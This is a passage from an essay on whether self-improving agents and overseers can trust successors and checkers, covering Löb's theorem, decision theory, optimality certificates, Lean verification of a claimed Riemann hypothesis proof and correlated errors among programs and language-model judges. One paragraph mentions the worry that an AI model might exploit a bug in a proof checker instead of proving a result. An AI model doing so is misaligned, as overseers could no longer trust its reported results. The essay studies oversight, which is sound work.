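An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the rule that whatever T₀ proves is true, including whatever it proves about each particular number. T₂ is T₁ plus the same rule about T₁, and so on.

| Agent's system | Strongest system on the list that it can approve |
|---|---|
| T₃ | T₂ |
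| T₂ | T₁ |
| T₁ | T₀ |
| T₀ | none |

A program that starts with T₃ can have three generations of successors, and one that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a hundred. If a program starts with a system that combines all of these, its successor still has to use some particular Tₙ, so only finitely many generations can follow. Logicians can extend the list beyond the finite numbers using ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals also ends.

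An agent that meant to improve itself would also build successors that are worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. T₁ can prove that the player always beats every hydra, but T₀ can prove this only for each given height separately, not for all hydras at once.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to continue the chain. In one, each agent trusts the next without their proof systems getting weaker, but an agent based on Peano arithmetic must believe that standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is contradictory. In another, each agent reasons about an unspecified number k of remaining steps, and a successor's proof that a plan is safe for k steps lets its parent conclude only that the plan is safe for k − 1. The designers can show that k may be as large as they like, but the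 agent never learns how large it is. These constructions show that the obstacle isn't absolute, but nobody would want to build an agent with such beliefs.

### Systems that do vouch for themselves

Gödel's theorem applies only to systems with enough arithmetic. Dan Willard spent decades studying systems that fall just short, including in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020). Some of his systems can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product. The usual way of building a self-referring sentence relies on multiplying very large code numbers, so Gödel's argument fails in these systems, and they can prove their own consistency. Pakhomov's *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) gives a similar result for set theory.

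The agent gives up a large part of ordinary mathematics and still doesn't get what it needs, because a consistent system can prove falsehoods. For example, adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic produces a consistent system. To approve a successor, an agent has to know that the successor's conclusions will be true, not just that they won't contradict each other.

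Weaver keeps full arithmetic and changes what the agent proves. He calls a statement assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. His system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. It also handles the dam example, because if each year's statement is assertible, so is the statement about every year. But it has no general rule that lets the agent infer P from "P is assertible". A machine in this system can act on its assistant's word only if its designer has permitted it to act on assertible statements. That permission comes from the designer's trust in the system, since the machine hasn't proved that assertible statements are true.

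### Trust without proof

The obstacle looks less serious for agents that reason with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it has more time to think. Each probability works like a price in a betting market, where a ticket pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

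Such a reasoner comes to trust arithmetic much as people do. For any rule that generates huge numbers, it eventually becomes almost certain that no proof shorter than those numbers derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic. But the probability it gives to the claim that no proof of any length does so stays strictly between 0 and 1.

It also comes to trust its own future judgment. Roughly,

P_now(S | P_later(S) > p) ≳ p

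where P_now and P_later are its present and future probabilities for a statement S. If it learned that it would later consider S more than 95 percent likely, it would now give S a probability of at least about 95 percent, even if S had seemed unlikely before.

The exact theorem is slightly weaker because of sentences like "On day n, the reasoner will give this sentence a probability below 80 percent." A high probability would make this sentence false, and a low one would make it true. The reasoner's probability settles so close to 80 percent that no fast trader can tell whether it will be above or below. The theorem blurs the threshold p a little, so the reasoner can trust its future self in general without trusting it on the exact probability of a sentence like this.

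These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the theorems put no limit on how slowly the probabilities converge. They also come from a proof by Garrabrant and colleagues, not from the reasoner's trust in itself.

Agents can also replace proofs with tests. A Gödel machine is a program that rewrites part of itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead requires statistical evidence and divides a fixed risk of error among all future changes. If the designer accepts a 5 percent risk of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement, the program might allow a 2.5 percent risk for the first change, 1.25 percent for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent. By the tenth change the allowed risk is about 0.005 percent, and the program will reject many real improvements because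 it can't collect enough evidence for them. The 5 percent limit also holds only if the tests are valid and measure the right objective, which the program can't establish by passing them.

### Is the obstacle real?

Rogers (2021), in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, argues that an agent can trust proofs in its formal system, T, without first proving that T is sound. An agent that acts on its proofs already assumes that their conclusions are true. It can't prove this within T, but it holds this belief about T from outside the system, and the same belief covers anyone else's proofs in T.

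This works for Weaver's assistant, which only supplies proofs, but not for a line of successors. If the belief that T is sound affects what the agent does, the agent is acting on T plus that belief, which is a stronger system. It can approve a successor that acts only on proofs in T, but not one that also acts on the belief, as the agent itself does. Each successor is then weaker than the agent that approved it, as before.

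Löb's theorem also has a version for proofs of limited length, so the problem doesn't disappear for real machines, which can only search for proofs up to some length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies this version to a program that cooperates with another program only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will cooperate too. Suppose two copies of this program meet, and let P be "both copies cooperate". If there is a short proof of P (□P), both copies will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. The system can prove this, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem it then proves P, and the copies cooperate.

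Löb's theorem creates trust here because a proof that the copies will cooperate makes them cooperate. A proof that a bridge is safe has no effect on the bridge, so the program that replaced the planner can't justify its successor this way.

A better objection is that no sensible agent acts only on proofs. People trust arithmetic because they have used it for centuries without finding a contradiction, and engineers verify particular programs although no method works for all programs. The obstacle is real for agents that demand proof, but an agent that accepts good evidence can often avoid it. Alston similarly thought people could have ordinary knowledge without fully reflective justification.

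### Newcomb's problem

Even an agent with perfectly reliable beliefs may have reason to distrust its future choices. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, a player may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

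| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Players who take one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Players who take both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the outcome, recommends taking one box. (It would do so with any predictor who is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.)

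Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so the theory recommends taking both.

Now suppose the player follows causal decision theory and hears about the game a week before the predictor makes its prediction. Becoming someone who takes one box will now cause the predictor to fill it. By the player's own theory, this is worth up to $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call a decision theory "in some sense inconsistent" if it recommends switching to another, and give causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem as an example.

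But the player wouldn't simply convert to evidential decision theory. If another predictor had made its prediction last month, nothing the player did now could change what was in that box. Causal decision theory would therefore recommend taking one box from predictors that haven't yet made their predictions and both boxes from those that have.

### Does this refute causal decision theory?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished self-defeating theories from self-effacing ones. A theory is self-defeating if people who follow it achieve its aims less well than they otherwise would. It is self-effacing if it tells people to stop believing it and believe something else. Parfit argued that a self-effacing theory may still be true.

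In one of his examples, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's family unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug even though he then acts irrationally. A causal decision theorist can similarly hold that it is rational to become a one-boxer and still irrational to take one box. These judgments are consistent because they concern different choices at different times.

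Critics reply that one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, which makes the theory look self-defeating as well. Its defenders answer that the two groups faced different boxes. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have left with nothing if she had taken only that box.

Parfit also imagined that Satan makes belief in the true theory of rationality have bad effects. Any theory would be self-effacing in such a world, so being self-effacing can't by itself show that a theory is false. But Newcomb's predictor is not much like Satan, because its response depends only on which boxes it predicts players will take, not on what they believe. Demski and colleagues make the same distinction when they call a decision problem fair if it doesn't punish an agent for how it thinks, as opposed to what it does.

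If the question is how to design an agent that will last, the case against causal decision theory is therefore stronger than Parfit's defense allows. A designer who installs the theory should expect the agent to replace it when given the chance. But this doesn't settle which boxes a player should take once the predictor has fixed their contents.

### Agents that keep their own decision theory

Evidential decision theory can also recommend its own replacement. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent following either evidential or causal decision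 theory would refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to bind itself to pay.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation, so it pays. In Dai's revised version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its results depend only on its outward behavior. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it, and the agent has already considered both. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything in advance makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

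Dai's original version is more realistic because it chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing this is its second choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to having pressed red the first time, pressing red is worth $5q and pressing green is worth $10(1 − q). It will press red if q is above two thirds, although pressing green both times would have earned more. Such an agent has a reason to switch to the revised version.

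Demski and colleagues prove that the original version also approves of itself if it never meets problems of this kind. Their simplest proof derives self-trust from the assumption that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". In a later proof, the agent reasons about how it makes decisions, but the proof severely limits the possible self-modifications and requires the agent to know how good its future choice will be without knowing what it will choose. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up, lets the agent make errors that shrink as it learns, but the guarantee then holds only on average over time.

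Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that the agent does not want to change. The agent could still be wrong, just as Lewis's immodest methods can recommend themselves and be wrong.

### Bringing in an outside prover

A separate automatic checker can't always certify a program's successor either. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate for program updates can always reach a decision and accept every real improvement and nothing else. Someone can write an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. The result still holds if the gate uses randomness and is allowed to err up to a third of the time.

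The gate can do better if it tests a limited number of updates for a limited time, since it can try them all. But this guarantees improvement only on the test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. In the town, each new bridge design might carry more traffic in its first year, when inspectors count the cars, but wear out sooner. An update may also change how the program chooses later updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that earlier guarantees then need checking again.

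The town could instead hire a logician to prove that the program's system, T₀, is sound. She can do this in T₁, but T₁ includes the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, which is what the town wanted her to prove. Anyone who doubts T₀ has at least as much reason to doubt T₁, since it has all of T₀'s axioms and one more assumption. A computer could check that each step of her proof follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true.

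Some outside proofs are more informative. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using only simple reasoning about finite strings of symbols and one principle about ordinals that Peano arithmetic can't prove. His assumptions don't include all of Peano arithmetic, so someone who doubts Peano arithmetic but accepts the principle could learn something from the proof, though they would need other grounds for accepting the principle.

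## When is checking a choice easier than making it?

Gentzen needed a new idea to prove that arithmetic is consistent, but a reader can confirm the steps of his proof without having to come up with one. An auditor who could check a plan this way could judge a planner much cleverer than she is. She would also be less likely to share the planner's mistakes, because she wouldn't have to redo the planning. Whether she can do this depends on what the planner claims, because it is often easy to check that an option is good but much harder to check that no other option is better.

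### A good route and the best route

Suppose the town's road inspector makes a round trip through 20 villages, and the planner wants the shortest route. This is the traveling salesman problem. Anyone can check that a proposed route is 480 miles long by adding up 20 distances. But a computer that checked whether it was the shortest by trying every alternative would have to measure 19!/2, or about 61 quadrillion, routes. At a billion routes a second, this would take almost two years, and with 30 villages it would take 140 trillion years. Better methods can solve the problem for 20 villages in moments, and researchers have used them to prove that particular routes through tens of thousands of points are the shortest, but nobody knows a method that is quick for every large case.

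Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions partly by whether the answers have certificates, which are short pieces of evidence that let anyone check an answer without redoing the work.

- A question is in P if a computer can answer it quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³.
- A question is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Is there a route shorter than 480 miles?" is in NP, because a route of 470 miles proves that the answer is yes.
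- A question is in coNP if every no answer has such a certificate. "Is this route the shortest?" is in coNP, because a shorter route proves that the answer is no.

A critic who finds a shorter route than the planner's can quickly prove that the planner's route is not the shortest, but there may be no short proof that a route is the shortest. Every question in NP can be translated into a question about routes, so if such short proofs always existed, NP and coNP would be the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

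As of late November 2026, nobody had proved even that P and NP differ. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the chance that they do at 96 percent. He had lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 percent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said roughly that a standard search problem in NP takes exponentially many steps. He raised it by a point when both companies proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Nobody had proved that NP and coNP differ either, since that would also show that P and NP differ. (A quick method for answering a question can confirm a no as easily as a yes, so if P and NP were the same, NP and coNP would be too.)

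It is often easier to show that a choice is close to the best. A computer can quickly find the shortest network of roads that connects all 20 villages. Suppose it is 430 miles long. Removing one leg from any round trip leaves a network that still connects every village, so no round trip can be shorter than 430 miles. The planner's 480-mile route is therefore at most 12 percent longer than the best one.

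For some problems, there is a limit to how close anyone can reliably get to the best answer. In Max Cut, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard method always gets at least about 88 percent of the maximum, and also produces an upper bound on the maximum that proves it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that doing even slightly better than such methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

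### A short proof that nothing is better

For one large class of problems, the best choice always has a certificate. Suppose the town has four work crews. A crew that repairs bridges produces a benefit of $3 million a year, and a crew that repairs roads produces $2 million. Each bridge crew needs a crane, and the town has two. If x is the number of bridge crews and y the number of road crews, the planner's problem is to

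maximize 3x + 2y

subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 2, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

This is a linear program, because the objective and the limits only add up fixed multiples of x and y. The planner proposes two crews of each kind, which gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10, or $10 million. To prove that nothing gives more, the planner doubles the first limit and adds the second:

2x + 2y ≤ 8

x ≤ 2

3x + 2y ≤ 10

Every allowed plan satisfies the first two lines, so it also satisfies the third. An auditor can confirm this in seconds, without knowing how the planner found the plan or looking at any other plan.

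The certificate consists of the two multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. With any other multipliers u and v, neither of them negative, the same steps give

(u + v)x + uy ≤ 4u + 2v

If u + v is at least 3 and u is at least 2, the left side is at least 3x + 2y, so no plan can be worth more than 4u + 2v. Multipliers of 3 and 0 give a ceiling of 12, which is correct but too high to prove that any plan is the best. Finding the lowest ceiling is another linear program, called the dual of the first. By the duality theorem, if a linear program has a best solution, the lowest ceiling equals that solution's value. The multipliers that give the lowest ceiling also show what more resources would be worth. A fifth crew would add $2 million, and a third crane would add $1 million.

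The theorem assumes that the planner can divide crews, such as by having one repair bridges for half the year. If a problem allows only whole numbers, the lowest ceiling may be higher than anything the planner can achieve. For example, if every bridge job takes two crews and the town has three, the ceiling is 1.5 jobs but the best whole number is 1. Rounding down is easy here, but closing the gap in a large problem can require working through an enormous number of separate cases. The traveling salesman problem is a whole-number problem of this kind, because a route either uses a road or doesn't.

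A certificate of optimality also doesn't show whether the planner's figures are right. Suppose a bridge crew is really worth $1 million, but the planner valued it at $3 million out of fondness for bridges. The multipliers still prove that two crews of each kind are best for the stated objective. But the plan is worth only 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = $6 million, and four road crews would have produced $8 million. The auditor can use the certificate to rule out a mistake in the search, but premise 2 still applies to the estimates.

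### Checking an answer without repeating the work

Some answers have to satisfy a condition that is quick to test. In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed using such conditions to check programs. It is hard to prove that a program works on every input, so their checker examines only the answer the program has just given. The checker should almost certainly accept the answer if the program is always correct, and almost certainly reject it if the answer is wrong. Blum and Kannan also required the checker's own work to take much less time than the program's. The checker therefore can't redo the calculation and has to use a different method, so it is less likely to make the same mistake.

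A well-known example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. To multiply two n-by-n matrices A and B, a program combines each row of A with each column of B, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the program outputs C as the product, the test checks it as follows.

1. Choose a column r of n random digits, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
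3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two results are the same.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), multiplying B by r gives (11, 15), and multiplying A by that gives (41, 93). Multiplying C by r gives (41, 94), which differs, so the test detects the error. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the test misses the error.

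A wrong product fails the test at least half the time, whatever the error. To see why, take a wrong entry in C and hold every digit of r fixed except the one that multiplies it. Changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the difference can't be zero in both cases. After 20 rounds with fresh random digits, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million.

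Multiplying an n × n matrix by a column takes about n² steps, so each round of the test, which does this three times, takes about 3n². Multiplying two such matrices the ordinary way takes about n³. For n = 1,000, that multiplication takes about a billion steps, while one round of the test takes about 3 million and 20 rounds take about 60 million.

For decades, nobody could rule out a way to multiply matrices in little more than n² steps, and many researchers expected to find one. Such a method would have left checking with almost no advantage for large matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the November 2026 proof that ruled this out. The best methods take about n^2.25 steps, and no method can achieve a lower exponent. OpenAI's paper also shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or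 divisions. The test needs only one round if each number in r comes from a million possible values instead of two. It then takes 3n² multiplications, which is below OpenAI's minimum for any n above 1,296.

Checking a matrix product is provably easier than computing it, at least for arithmetic circuits, which add, subtract, multiply and divide the matrix entries. Bill Gasarch points out in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that there is no such proof for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits.

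The search for the exponent also illustrates how hard it is to recognize the best option without a proof. OpenAI had shown in October that n^2.25 steps were enough. Gasarch writes that if nobody had improved on this for about a month, he would have started to think it was optimal. It was optimal, but progress had also stalled for decades near 2.37, which was not.

Blum and Kannan also let a checker question the program. Suppose a program says that two maps show different road networks, and not the same network with the villages renamed. The checker picks one of the maps at random, shuffles the names of the villages and asks the program whether the result matches the first map. If the networks really differ, a correct program always answers correctly. If they are the same, nothing in the shuffled map indicates which one it came from, so the program can only guess. It would guess right 20 times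 in a row less than once in a million attempts. This checker relies on the program it is checking, as Roxanne relied on her fuel gauge, but a wrong answer is very likely to fail the test. (Proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a weaker judge build on a related idea.)

### A proof too long to read

A mathematical proof is a certificate too, but a long one can be very hard to check by reading. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the code contained about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and not a single comment. A draft in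 ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

They could do this because Lean relies on a small program called the kernel. People and AI models can find a proof any way they like, including by guessing, but the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from fixed rules. For example, if a proof uses "A" and "A implies B" to conclude B, the kernel checks that the first statement really is the A in the second. This check requires no insight into prime numbers. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" where a proof should be, but Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, including that gap.

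The judge can therefore be far less intelligent than the agent. Claude helped find an argument that its human partner had not fully mastered, but a program that only applies rules could check it. Alpöge's timeline for the proof runs from October 6 to November 16, while one checker, con-leche, checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

The kernel may contain mistakes. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several checkers by different authors, in the hope that they won't all have the same bug. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people found a number of bugs in the kernel and other checkers. Some worried that an AI model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen a model try this without being asked to. In response, he wrote con-leche,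 a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. That formal proof relies on standard set theory, so it won't reassure anyone who doubts set theory.

The mathematicians Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) and Sutherland (2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*) published detailed records of their checks. The table combines results from both.

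| Check | What it could expose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | Missing or broken code | All 175,187 files compiled |
| List the assumptions | Gaps and added axioms | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Run every file through the kernel again | Invalid steps | The kernel accepted all the files |
| Run nanoda, a separate checker | Bugs in Lean's kernel | No errors in 1,484,729 declarations |
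| Run con-leche | Bugs in the other checkers or flaws in Lean's logic | Accepted |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | A different theorem under the same name | Exact match |

Some checkers did not give a verdict at first. Sutherland reports that older versions of two checkers stopped because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Another reached its step limit on five files, which passed when he raised the limit. No checker found an invalid step, so these failures were not evidence against the proof.

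Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, to run their checks. The verdicts came from the checkers; relying on Claude's opinion of the proof would have been a serious weakness. Both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the runs. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long and also written with Claude. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it, and all of them accepted it.

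### What a person still has to read

None of these checkers can check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch worries less about bugs in Lean than that Lean might be verifying a different theorem from the one its users intended.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers. That claim is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean will still accept it as a meaningful statement.

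We would discover this mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, "Every dam on this list is safe" is true and easy to prove if the list is empty.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only two lines in Lean. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes information about the primes. The hypothesis is that if the function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Mathematicians already knew about the zeros at the negative even numbers, so the statement rightly excludes them. The reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which experts had examined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on the formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared. The statement was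 therefore an external standard that neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust to suit their argument.

Other theorems require much more reading. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem in algebra. A reader has to go through about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions to understand the statement, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that someone has proved it. This makes sense, because many mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false. But a proof gives little protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

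A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The formal proof about matrix multiplication establishes the exponent of 2.25, but Maier notes that it doesn't allow division or cover the exact minimum of n^2.25/2.

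Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. If the proofs had been completely formalized, Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step and the results that depended on it.

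Informal checking can still find errors quickly. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that appeared on the same day as Alpöge's proof and claimed the same result. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Finding none would not have shown that it was correct, just as failing to find a shorter route doesn't prove that a route is the shortest.

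### Choices without a certificate

The town's choice between the bridge, the clinic and the reservoir has no certificate of this kind. An auditor can check the planner's arithmetic, a project's cost against the budget and the dam's design against the engineering rules. But the reservoir's expected value of $14 million is an estimate from other towns' records, and no calculation can prove that those towns are a good guide to this one. The planner may also have left out a better option, such as repairing leaks in the existing pipes. The multipliers in the linear program ruled out every other plan because the limits defined exactly which plans were possible, but nobody can write down limits that define every project a town might think of.

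Most practical choices are like this, including whom to hire, which treatment to try and where to invest. For some of them, checking is much harder than choosing. The planner can pick the reservoir in a second by drawing lots, but it might take decades of rainfall to find out what it was worth, and the town would still not know how the clinic would have turned out. In the meantime, the town can ask an auditor for a second opinion, but that won't help much if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the planner.

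## What makes a second judge independent of the first?

Suppose the planner overlooks 10 percent of the flaws in the town's plans, and the town hires an auditor who also overlooks 10 percent. If her oversights are unrelated to the planner's, only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of the flaws get past both. But if she learned the same trade from the same teachers, she will tend to overlook the same things, and many more flaws will get through even though she is just as skilled.

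### The cost of a shared weakness

Two judges have independent errors when a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Correlation measures how far their errors are from independent. Let X be 1 if the planner misses a flaw and 0 if not, and define Y the same way for the auditor. Both judges miss flaws at the same rate, p, so X and Y each average p. Since XY is 1 only when both miss, its average is the probability that a flaw gets past both.

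- The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of their averages. The average of XY is therefore p² plus the covariance.
- The correlation r is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations.
- X is always 0 or 1, so X² equals X and the variance of X is p − p², or p(1 − p). Y has the same variance, so the product of the standard deviations is also p(1 − p).

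This gives

probability that both miss = p² + r p(1 − p)

With a miss rate of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055.

| Correlation | Flaws that both miss | Share of the planner's misses that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The town can't detect this problem from how often the two judges agree. Independent judges with these miss rates would agree on about 82 percent of the flaws, either both catching or both missing them. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would agree on about 91 percent. That looks more reassuring, but it is worse because both judges would miss the same flaw more often.

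Judges can have correlated errors without ever influencing each other. Suppose two flaws in every eleven are hard to see, and each judge, working alone, misses 55 percent of those but catches all the others. Each judge then misses 10 percent of all flaws (2/11 × 0.55), and both miss the same flaw 5.5 percent of the time (2/11 × 0.55²). Separating the judges would prevent copying, but it wouldn't make the hard flaws easier to see.

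### Programs written apart

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Software engineers once hoped that separating the teams would make the versions fail independently. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a thousand, the majority would fail on only about three inputs in a million.

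Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, which ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

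Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. They actually failed together on 1,255, and eight versions failed at once on two of the inputs. Using two universities didn't help, since all the shared faults in a preliminary analysis involved versions from both. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it does when a computer rounds its numbers.

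About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that testing removes a programmer's individual slips but leaves the misconceptions that many programmers share. If so, an auditor who checks a plan after the planner has checked it is likely to miss more of the remaining flaws than her general miss rate suggests, because they are the ones people tend to miss.

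The experiment used one small problem and student programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated it with AI agents that used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty versions made the same mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that covers them.

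Voting still helped. Single versions failed on an average of 387 inputs, and majorities of three on 131. But one very bad version caused more than half of the single-version failures, and the others averaged about 173. Voting easily removes an error that only one version makes, but it did much less about the shared mistake in geometry. Nearly a third of the groups of three still failed, on an average of about 416 inputs each, and no group failed on more than 419.

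### Language models that err alike

The same problem arises when one language model checks another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from guessing. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

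Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models by comparing the answers with their own. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models. It also underrates stronger ones, because it marks right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 percent to 41. Self-preference therefore seems to extend to other models that answer like the judge. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more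 similar mistakes, so replacing a judge with a more capable one might reduce independence.

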